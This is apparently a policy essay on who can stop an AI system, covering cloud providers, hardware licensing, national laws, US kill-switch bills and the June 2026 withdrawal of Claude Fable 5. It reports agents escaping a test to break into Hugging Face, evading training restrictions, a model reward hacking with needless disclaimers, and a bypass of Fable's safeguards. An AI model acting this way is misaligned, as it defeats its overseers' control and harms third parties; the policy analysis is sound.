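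Because the cloud market is so concentrated, a government that wanted to stop an AI system would have few companies to contact, but a broad order to one of them could also take down the government's own services. In a House of Commons debate in June 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the chair of the science and technology committee, Chi Onwurah, cited an official estimate that Amazon and Microsoft together hold 70 to 80 per cent of Britain's public cloud market. Another MP, Victoria Collins, said that about 55 per cent of central government organisations kept more than 60 per cent of their systems in the cloud, mostly with two American companies.

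Even in a concentrated cloud market, one company may be unable to stop a developer, because the largest developers rent from several clouds at once. By late 2025 Anthropic was using both Amazon's and Google's chips, and OpenAI, which had long depended on Microsoft, had agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. If one cloud cut off a developer's inference, the developer could send its users' requests to another, to the extent that it had capacity there. A single training run is harder to move, because its processors have to exchange data constantly and are usually in one place or a few linked ones. A cloud company can therefore stop a training run more easily than it can stop agents already at work, which run on inference.

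### Proposals to make stopping a duty

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required compute providers to be able to shut down customers' computing resources, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill placed duties on developers, but also on operators of computing clusters, defined as linked machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. If a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it meant to train such a model, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

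The section would have given operators some of the information they lacked, since they would at least have known who was training a large model. It would have required them to have a working switch but set no rule for when to use it. It also would not have covered a dangerous agent running on modest hardware. Newsom made a broader version of that objection when he vetoed the bill, arguing that it targeted the largest and most expensive models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

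A much more detailed British proposal came in 2026, when Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the support of eleven colleagues from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independent benches. The amendment, published by UK Parliament as *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving the Secretary of State power to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach or failure of an important computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

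The press called this a "kill switch", as in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, but the more useful provisions concerned preparation. Data-centre operators would have had to:

- install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown;
- maintain a secure channel for receiving the order;
- hold regular emergency exercises;
- report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

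Failing to meet these requirements would have been a criminal offence. If the Secretary of State reasonably believed that an operator was committing or about to commit this offence, officials could themselves have closed the premises or turned off the systems. The operator would then have received written reasons and could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. The Secretary of State would also have had to report any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days.

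Drills and reviews before reopening would address failures like Knight's lack of a shutdown procedure and OpenAI's premature restart of its evaluations. The secure channel matters because attackers could send false shutdown orders. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator's privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A data centre that obeyed a forged government order would do far more damage.

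The amendment in the UK Parliament covered only emergencies involving an AI system available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to the operators of essential services. This left a large gap, because the power would probably not have reached the internal research models behind the Hugging Face attack, even if they had been running in Britain. The amendment also did not expressly require trying the narrower option, stopping one AI system, before closing a whole data centre. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

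Sobel's amendment failed without a vote when the Commons debated it on 16 June 2026. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the bill already gave the government enough power. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he said the Secretary of State could direct a regulated organisation when a threat to its network endangered national security, and could for example require it to "cease using and isolate an AI model". The Commons passed the bill the same day and sent it to the House of Lords.

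Narayan's answer dealt more with the authority to order a stop than with the capacity to carry it out. Ordering a hospital to stop using a model protects the hospital, but the model keeps running for everyone else. The bill puts data centres under the regulation of Ofcom, the communications regulator, so the government might be able to direct them too, but an operator might have no tested way to comply. A written submission published by UK Parliament complained that the bill lacked an adequate framework for safely shutting down compromised AI systems.

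Some evidence suggests that capacity is the more pressing problem for agents. Perez had two language models from different companies classify 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. Where a stop might have been possible but did not happen, there was mostly no technical means of stopping agents and physical machines such as vehicles. With deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, someone usually had the means but no clear authority to use it. People chose which incidents to report, so the shares may not hold for AI use in general, but the difference between the two groups supports the amendment's emphasis on equipment and drills.

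American export controls were written for goods that cross a border, so a foreign company that cannot buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one over the internet, from a data centre in a third country or in the United States itself. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the Commerce Department regulate this kind of remote access as it regulates exports.

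Perez notes that export controls don't regulate how chips are operated, and the bill would bring the law closer to doing so. A cloud company might have to refuse or cut off a foreign customer that had no licence. But this would depend on who and where the customer is, and on the risk of what it might do with the chips. The bill would not cover an American company running the same dangerous agent on the same servers. It would also rely on cloud companies to know who their customers really are, which is difficult when a customer rents through a subsidiary or a reseller.

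Perez proposes a more direct power. During an emergency, a public agency could order companies that provide compute, host models or run the gateways between AI agents and their tools to interrupt a specified activity. Each order would give reasons, limit disruption to other users, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless the agency renewed it. On Perez's reading, the American AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would not grant this power, because its orders go to the company operating the AI, not to its compute provider.

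### Processors that need a renewed licence

All these proposals depend on somebody noticing a problem and sending an order. Some researchers instead propose processors that stop unless somebody regularly permits them to continue.

A licence in this sense is a short digital message. The issuer, which could be the chip's manufacturer or a regulator, signs it with a secret key. A security module in the processor checks the signature, confirms that the licence is meant for that particular chip, and allows the chip to run for a set time or number of calculations. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence. The chip need not stay connected to the internet, because the data centre's staff can load the licence from a file. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes this "offline licensing"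 in a plan to prevent training runs above an agreed size. The plan also includes hardware caps on the number of calculations and limits on how many chips can work together.

The main attraction of such licences is that an agent could be stopped without the cooperation of the developer, the cloud company or the agent itself. Even if the agent blocked a shutdown order, its processors would still stop. Perez thinks the licences would also partly address a weakness he sees in most AI laws, which let the regulated company judge whether it has crossed the threshold for stopping. He adds that the benefit depends on who decides on renewals and what evidence they have.

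Licences work poorly in an emergency, however, because they stop chips slowly. If each lasts 30 days and the renewal dates are spread evenly, half the chips will still be running 15 days after the issuer stops renewing. Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner but make the system more fragile. With one-day licences, a fault at the issuer could shut down every data centre that depended on it by the next day.

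Both the module and the licensing system are open to attack. A chip's owner has physical access to it and may have years to find a way around the module, especially if the owner is a government. Someone who stole the issuer's secret key could issue unlimited licences, and someone who broke into the renewal system could cut off chips all over the world. In August 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, rejected kill switches in its products, saying they would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. Nvidia had a commercial reason to object, because the Chinese authorities had just questioned it about possible hidden controls in chips it sold there. But the objection is hard to dismiss, because customers will avoid chips that another country can switch off.

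British MPs showed how strong that suspicion can be in the debate that considered Sobel's amendment. According to Westminster Brief's transcript, Matt Western MP described the alarm in Norway and Denmark over hundreds of imported Chinese buses that could apparently be disabled remotely. Other MPs wanted action against Chinese communication modules for the same reason. A government may welcome an off switch it controls but see the same switch as a threat in a rival's hands. Beijing, and perhaps London, would see a chip licence issued in Washington as that kind of threat. The licence would also give Washington leverage in disputes unrelated to AI safety.

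Controls built into the hardware are not ready. Barnett and colleagues gave these controls their lowest grade, used for tools that have no working prototype or whose important details are still undefined. Al Ramiah and colleagues are more optimistic about the overall plan, but they too acknowledge that mechanisms requiring hardware changes need more work. Even a finished design would apply mainly to new chips, so processors already in data centres could keep running without it for years.

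### Landlord, investor and rival

The largest compute providers have invested heavily in the developers they might have to stop, so they are not neutral judges of when to do so. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google also owns a share of the company. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. All three providers also earn revenue from the computing these developers use. A provider that suspended one of them would therefore lose a large customer and reduce the value of its own investment.

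The same companies also build models that compete with those of their customers. This gives them an opposing motive, because cutting off a rival's model could win them its users. Even a justified suspension would look suspicious, and it would be hard to defend publicly if the evidence was confidential. The two motives do not cancel out, because a company might be too lenient with a developer it partly owns and too strict with one it does not.

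Stock exchanges also have conflicts of interest, since they earn fees from the firms they might disconnect. But the SEC reviews their rules, and market-wide halts are triggered by a published threshold that no exchange can adjust to favour a customer. Cloud contracts leave the decision to cut off a customer to the provider's judgment. An order from a public agency, with written reasons and a right of appeal, would remove some of that discretion and protect the provider from accusations of sabotaging a competitor.

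Compute providers can do less to stop models whose developers run their own data centres. Google develops frontier models, designs the processors they run on and owns the data centres. It can stop one of its own models without anyone's cooperation, but if it chooses not to, no separate compute provider could step in.

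## What national governments can order

If a developer runs its models in its own data centres, as Google does, a government is the only outsider that can order a stop. Few governments have passed laws for this purpose. Perez surveyed forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services, and only seven contain a binding rule about stopping. The European Union, Vietnam and California have one each, and China and South Korea have two each.

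Perez counted any binding rule that lets a public authority order a halt, makes a company carry one out, or requires developers to build in the means to halt. His count somewhat understates how much law there is for stopping AI. Thirteen of the thirty-three instruments without such a rule are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all deal with much the same problem. He also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, though officials have used those laws to stop AI. In 2021, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars. Of the 241 stops in Perez's collection of AI incidents, agencies or other executive bodies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41, while built-in technical switches accounted for only 32.

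General-purpose AI is still not covered, because a vehicle regulator has no authority over a chatbot or a coding agent. None of the seven laws targets companies that run servers, make chips or supply power, so a government has to act through whoever develops, sells or uses the system. California's law is also very narrow. It requires a company to revoke a customer's licence for a generative AI system if the customer has disabled the feature that marks output as AI-made. The other six give public authorities broader powers.

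| Law | Who can order the stop | On what finding | What stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate | The model's availability on the EU market |
| EU AI Act, Articles 79, 82 and 83 | A national market surveillance authority | The system presents a risk, or its provider has not met formal requirements | Sale of the system and, after a recall, its use |
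| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | A shutdown is necessary to prevent imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation has shown that a company broke the Act | The violation, which may mean the service |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | The responsible state agency | A serious incident has happened and a suspension is necessary | The running system |
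| China, rules on generative AI (2023) and human-like AI (2026) | The cyberspace regulator and other departments | A provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | The service |

### Europe's powers over models and systems

Article 93 of the EU AI Act is the only binding rule in the survey that applies to general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers make. The Commission can "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, but a developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. Perez's discussion of it, from October, mentions no case in which the Commission has used it.

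The power covers only the model's availability on the European market, so a developer could obey and still run the model for its own research or for customers elsewhere. The power does not apply to a model that the developer has never offered to anyone, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

The Commission also depends on others to warn it of problems. A panel of independent scientists can alert it if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, but only the Commission can demand access to the model from its developer.

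National authorities deal with AI systems, meaning products built on models. If a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, the authority can give the company up to 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it, and must step in if the company does not. The authority can also act against a system that follows every rule but is still dangerous. These powers can apply to a system already in use, because the Act defines a recall to include "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have.

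The Act separately requires a stop button, or something similar, on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. The deployer's staff can press it, but no authority can order them to. Perez points out that the Act does not connect the button to the regulators it creates. Similarly, Knight Capital had a position limit that was not connected to its means of blocking orders.

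### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea's emergency shutdown is the broadest of these powers on paper. Any agency head can ask a developer, provider or user to shut a system down, even before anyone has been hurt, and whoever receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to. The law has contained this power since 2020, but it doesn't require anyone to build a shutdown function, and the science minister can only recommend building one. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, since it belongs to every agency and no agency has prepared to use it. Korea's newer AI law supports his doubts, since it mentions the emergency shutdown only once, to fund research into how it might work.

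Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, comes closer to a usable emergency power. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the state agency can require a suspension without waiting to see whether they do. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, the agency can act earlier, as soon as it decides that a system risks causing serious harm. That preventive power ends with a transition period, in March 2027 for most systems and in September 2027 for healthcare, education and finance, after which the agency will have to wait for an incident before it can act.

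China wrote its rules mainly to control information. Under the 2023 rules, a provider that finds its service producing illegal content must stop the output, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider will not correct the problem. The rules on human-like AI, in force since July 2026, also require a provider that discovers a major security threat in its service to limit or stop the service and keep the records. Fines under these newer rules are capped at 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000), so suspension is a much greater threat to a large company.

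Suspending a service ends public access to it, but the provider may keep running the model behind it. This is enough for a chatbot that gives illegal advice. It would not stop agents that a developer runs for itself, such as OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which had no customers.

### Two bills in the US Congress

The United States has no comparable law. When the government wanted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026, it used export controls. Two bills introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 would create a dedicated power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, comes from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is a much longer bill about the oversight of frontier developers, and its section 8 deals with emergency orders. The table is based on the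 July texts of both bills.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | An "imminent catastrophic risk" exists; no incident is necessary |
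| Companies covered | Those that operate an AI system costing over $100 million in computing to develop, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 calculations |
| Training | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Internal use | Unclear | Covered |
| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order; up to $2 million a day for other violations | Up to $10 million a day; for wilful violations, a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both |
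| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | A hearing at the Commerce Department; a federal court once the order is final |
| Verification | Audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review | None specified in section 8 |

The biggest difference is in the triggers. The Kill Switch Act covers four kinds of incident, and only one requires actual harm: unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The others are interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, the system concealing itself from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

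Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would instead have to find a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The risk must be present or impending, and it must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

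The triggers in the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act cover different dangers, and a government would want both. If a developer discovered before release that its model could give a novice working instructions for a dangerous new virus, the Commerce Department could block the release under the FRONTIER Act. The Homeland Security Department could do nothing under the Kill Switch Act, because no incident would have occurred. If an agent already on the market hid some of its actions from its monitor but had done no damage, Homeland Security could act, while Commerce would struggle to show an imminent catastrophe.

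The FRONTIER Act plainly reaches further into the company. An order could suspend training, release or internal use, wholly or in part, and would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. The Kill Switch Act lists four measures that a company must be able to take:

- stopping inference;
- ending users' access;
- suspending a particular account, user or pattern of use;
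- shutting the system down.

None of these is a training pause. The Secretary could argue that the list is not complete, because an order "may include" any of them, but a company would have good grounds to object.

OpenAI would qualify as a covered company under the Kill Switch Act because of the models it sells, but the bill doesn't clearly say whether an order could extend to an expensive model that it uses only internally. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) treats the bill as applying only to systems offered to others. The Kill Switch Act wouldn't cover a company that has trained a powerful model but sells nothing, though the FRONTIER Act would.

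Both bills would keep an order in force while the company appeals. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have five days to answer a petition, and failure to answer would count as a refusal, but the company could go to court immediately. The FRONTIER Act would provide a fuller hearing, in which the Commerce Department would have to hand over the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. But courts could not review the first, provisional order until the department had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law was unconstitutional.

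The Kill Switch Act has the larger daily fine, at $20 million. That would ruin the smallest company it covers, which would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology. A company earning $100 million a day could pay the fine for some time, and might choose to if obeying the order meant losing most of that income. The FRONTIER Act's prison sentences might worry executives more, since they cannot pass these on to shareholders as they can a fine.

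Only the Kill Switch Act would have the government check that a system had stopped after an order. It would also require companies to maintain a way to stop their systems before any order is issued, and to preserve the model weights and records once they receive one. The FRONTIER Act has none of these requirements, although each of its orders would have to state what the company must do to have it lifted.

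Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted to pass it before the new Congress in January. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, so the idea has a senior sponsor even if the bill expires. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925 (119th)*, the FRONTIER Act went to two other committees. Trahan's office published an outline of a revised version on 19 November.

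*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two proposals from early December that compete with Trahan's revision: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act from three House members. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would go furthest, by requiring developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

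### An escape from a test

Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website carries the date 13 July, however, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. This may explain why the wording fits the case so badly. As Broadband Breakfast points out, a covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. (Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

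OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was part of the test, because the agents attacked Hugging Face while working on their assigned tasks. The government could have replied that the bill requires red-teaming to take place "in a controlled environment". OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The government's reading is more sensible, since a company could otherwise escape the law by calling any activity a test. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI would still have had an argument in court.

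The bill might have covered the events of May 2026 more easily, when OpenAI's agents got around the restrictions on their internet access during training. Training is not obviously a form of testing, so the exemption for tests might not have applied, and the bill lists a system altering its safety restrictions without permission as an example of lost control. It would still have been unclear whether an order could apply to an internal model. In July, Homeland Security could have avoided that question by naming GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling and which had played a smaller part in the attack, but the exemption for tests would still have been a problem.

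The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, and its emergency powers have no exemption for tests. But the agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, far short of $1 billion in damage, so Commerce would have had to argue that agents able to break into dozens of servers, and later into OpenAI's own research cluster, were about to do something far worse. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reads any escape from a test environment as a "critical safety incident", but that term governs what developers must report and does not by itself permit an order to stop.

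The Kill Switch Act could borrow better wording from the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI. When these define which deceptions a developer must report, they exempt only behaviour that an evaluation was "designed to elicit". OpenAI designed its test to elicit attacks on practice targets, not on another company. The Kill Switch Act could instead end its exemption once a system affects a computer outside the test. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam also wanted new language on containment in the FRONTIER Act because of the Hugging Face attack.

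### A cloud that sells another company's model

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out servers and also sell access to models that other companies developed. The Kill Switch Act could cover them as sellers of model access, because its definition of a covered company doesn't depend on who trained the model. A cloud company that runs a developer's model on its own servers for its own customers operates the technology and offers it to others. To be covered, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

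Whether the bill covers a cloud company could depend on accounting. Suppose customers pay the company $800 million a year to use a developer's model, and the company passes $500 million to the developer. If the full $800 million counts as the cloud company's gross revenue, the bill covers it. If the company is only collecting payments on the developer's behalf, it may record just its $300 million commission and fall below the threshold. The bill doesn't specify which figure to use, or how to divide the revenue from a product, such as an office suite, in which the model is only one part.

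Perez is right that the bill would not apply to a cloud company that only rents servers to a developer. But a cloud company that sells the model itself is also an operator, so the bill could apply to more compute providers than he suggests.

This matters because a popular model runs in several places at once, and an order to the developer would not automatically stop the copies that a cloud company runs for its own customers. Homeland Security might have to send the cloud company a separate order, but the bill permits orders only to the company "at issue" in the incident. If an agent misbehaved on the developer's own service, the cloud company could reply that nothing had happened on its servers. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because its orders would bind both the developer they name and anyone who knows about the order and helps the developer with the suspended activity. That would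 probably include a cloud company selling the model under contract.

### The case for writing the power into law

A government without clear authority may still stop a model, as the export-control order of June 2026 showed, so the choice is often between a stop with rules and one without. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, by Maldonado, argues that stops without rules are expensive. In the Fable 5 dispute, the government presented its evidence orally, the two sides gave conflicting accounts, and the settlement produced no published standard for the next case. Customers who fear another sudden shutdown will pay for backup suppliers or keep American models out of their most important work. Maldonado wants written notice, time to respond, an appeal, and the use of narrower measures before a full shutdown.

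The FRONTIER Act does fairly well against that list. It requires written reasons for a final order and normally gives the company a chance to fix the problem first. The Kill Switch Act calls for a proportionate response and allows an appeal, but it doesn't require the Secretary to give the company reasons. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news story on his website, Lieu argued for his bill more simply, calling for "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models.

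However, agents may lack a technical means of being stopped rather than someone with the authority to stop them. Perez found that autonomous systems more often lack such a means, which favours the Kill Switch Act's requirement to maintain a working shutdown capability. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement. The evidence is thin, though, because only six of the 30 autonomous systems that lacked a technical means of being stopped were software agents. Most of the others were vehicles and robots.

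### Misuse, expertise and published weights

Critics fear that officials would abuse the Kill Switch Act, although the bill limits their power. The Secretary would have to identify an incident, keep the response proportionate and report to Congress, and a court could overturn the order. Charles (2026) therefore overstates the risk in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* by claiming that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". But the bill's definition of lost control is loose enough to cause concern. AI models often pursue small goals that nobody intended, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview did when it added needless disclaimers to collect a reward. An official with a grudge against a developer could build a case on similar behaviour in a public model, and the order would stand while the court considered it.

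The FRONTIER Act's higher threshold of harm would make such a case much harder to build. The Act's weakness is that the Secretary who issues a provisional order can also choose the officer who hears the company's objections, and judges cannot review the order until it is final. Allowing a judge to suspend a provisional order within a few days would fix much of this weakness, but it could also let a dangerous model be released too early.

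Officials acting in good faith could still get the decision wrong for lack of expertise. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an online critique, lists the many jobs the bill gives its new office in the Commerce Department. The office would write rules, review incident reports, license independent auditors, collect fees and advise on emergency orders. The Secretary could overrule its advice. The Kill Switch Act relies on CISA, an existing agency that protects computer networks. Its staff would be well placed to judge an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but less so to judge a model's knowledge of biology.

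More reporting will not by itself prepare officials to act. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York will require reports to an office in its Department of Financial Services. Perez notes that neither state's law specifies what the recipient should do with a report or ensures that anyone there can understand it. The auditors in the FRONTIER Act might help, because they would examine the largest developers before an emergency. The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security demand documents and testimony, but officials would need to know what to ask for.

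Neither bill could fully shut down a model whose weights have been openly released, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it. Maldonado concludes that a shutdown power works fully only for models that a company hosts itself, and that an open model should be examined before its release. Only the FRONTIER Act would let the government act before release, because it defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, so an emergency order could block publication. The Kill Switch Act requires an incident first, and by then thousands of people may have copies. Even under the FRONTIER Act, an order issued after release would bind only the developer and those working with it, not a stranger running a downloaded copy.

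Before restricting an American model, the government would also have to show, under Maldonado's proposal, that open or foreign models do not already offer the same capability. This is a good test when the worry is what people might do with the model, since they could switch to another one. It works less well when the model itself is causing the harm, because stopping an agent that is breaking into other companies' systems prevents harm even if other models could do the same.

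## When layers disagree: overlapping authority and the June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after releasing them. Amazon, a compute provider, raised the alarm, and the Commerce Department ordered restrictions. Anthropic, the developer, thought the alarm unjustified but switched the models off. The main factual dispute was whether other models could already do what had alarmed Amazon.

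Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of vetted organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a report that someone had got around them was bound to worry officials.

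### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic had told the government the date several times and heard no objection. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

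Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited only a national security threat. The deadline passed with the models still running. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

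The stop therefore came about nine hours after the phone call but less than five hours after the letter. For almost three hours before the letter, the deadline had passed and the government was still demanding a stop it had not ordered in writing.

Fable also ran in places that Anthropic did not control. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, said on release day that customers could use the model through Amazon Bedrock, which keeps their data inside AWS's infrastructure, or through a version of Anthropic's platform that Anthropic operates and AWS bills for. Microsoft sold the model through its Foundry service and through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and Google Cloud also offered it.

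The cloud providers removed the models because Anthropic asked them to. AWS told customers in a notice that Anthropic had requested the removal for all users in all regions. The notice was posted at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, according to the timestamp in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable across Copilot the same day, citing Anthropic's announcement. Other Claude models stayed available everywhere. Microsoft moved Claude in Foundry to general availability on 29 June, while Fable and Mythos were still caught up in the dispute, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

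Amazon was worried enough to call the Treasury Secretary on Thursday, but its notice on Friday gave Anthropic's request as the reason for removing the models and did not mention its own findings. Amazon declined to discuss the calls, except to say that governments often ask its advice on security. Withdrawing Fable from Bedrock alone would have achieved little, because anyone could still have got it from Anthropic, Microsoft or Google. If Anthropic would not act, only the government could stop the model everywhere.

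### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Commerce used export controls, the licensing rules for goods and technology that could strengthen a foreign military. It sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce has often sent them to chip companies to block sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter applied "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

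The letter covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. It could do so because export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. The ban applied to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, although permanent residents did not count as foreign. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

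With more time, Commerce used the same legal tool to impose a much narrower stop. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. Commerce could have started with such a list, or given Anthropic a few days to draw one up, if it was willing to leave the models running in the meantime.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Commerce relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The regulation is an awkward basis for the order, which also covered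 Canadians and Britons.

A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Commerce had said that using cloud software was not, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that were still on its website. A user of Fable sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the weights. Commerce might reply that a foreign company could use millions of answers to train a copycat model (a process called distillation), so access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak, because deemed-export rules do not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

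Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) suggested another route in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*: some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might be controlled technology. But the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. Export controls fit the weights best, and a control on the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff and almost none of its customers. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, which suggests that many of its members thought Commerce had no power over remote access.

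Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in late June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls about a week later, which left little for a court to undo. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it, so the order's doubtful legal basis did not make the stop less effective.

### What the Amazon report showed

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass could give users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had first responded that there was no real issue. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the matter.

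Anthropic described the bypass on 12 June as little more than asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller account and acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

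Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's reaction seemed far out of line with its contents. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a neutral choice of reader. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department itself, examined Fable's original and improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

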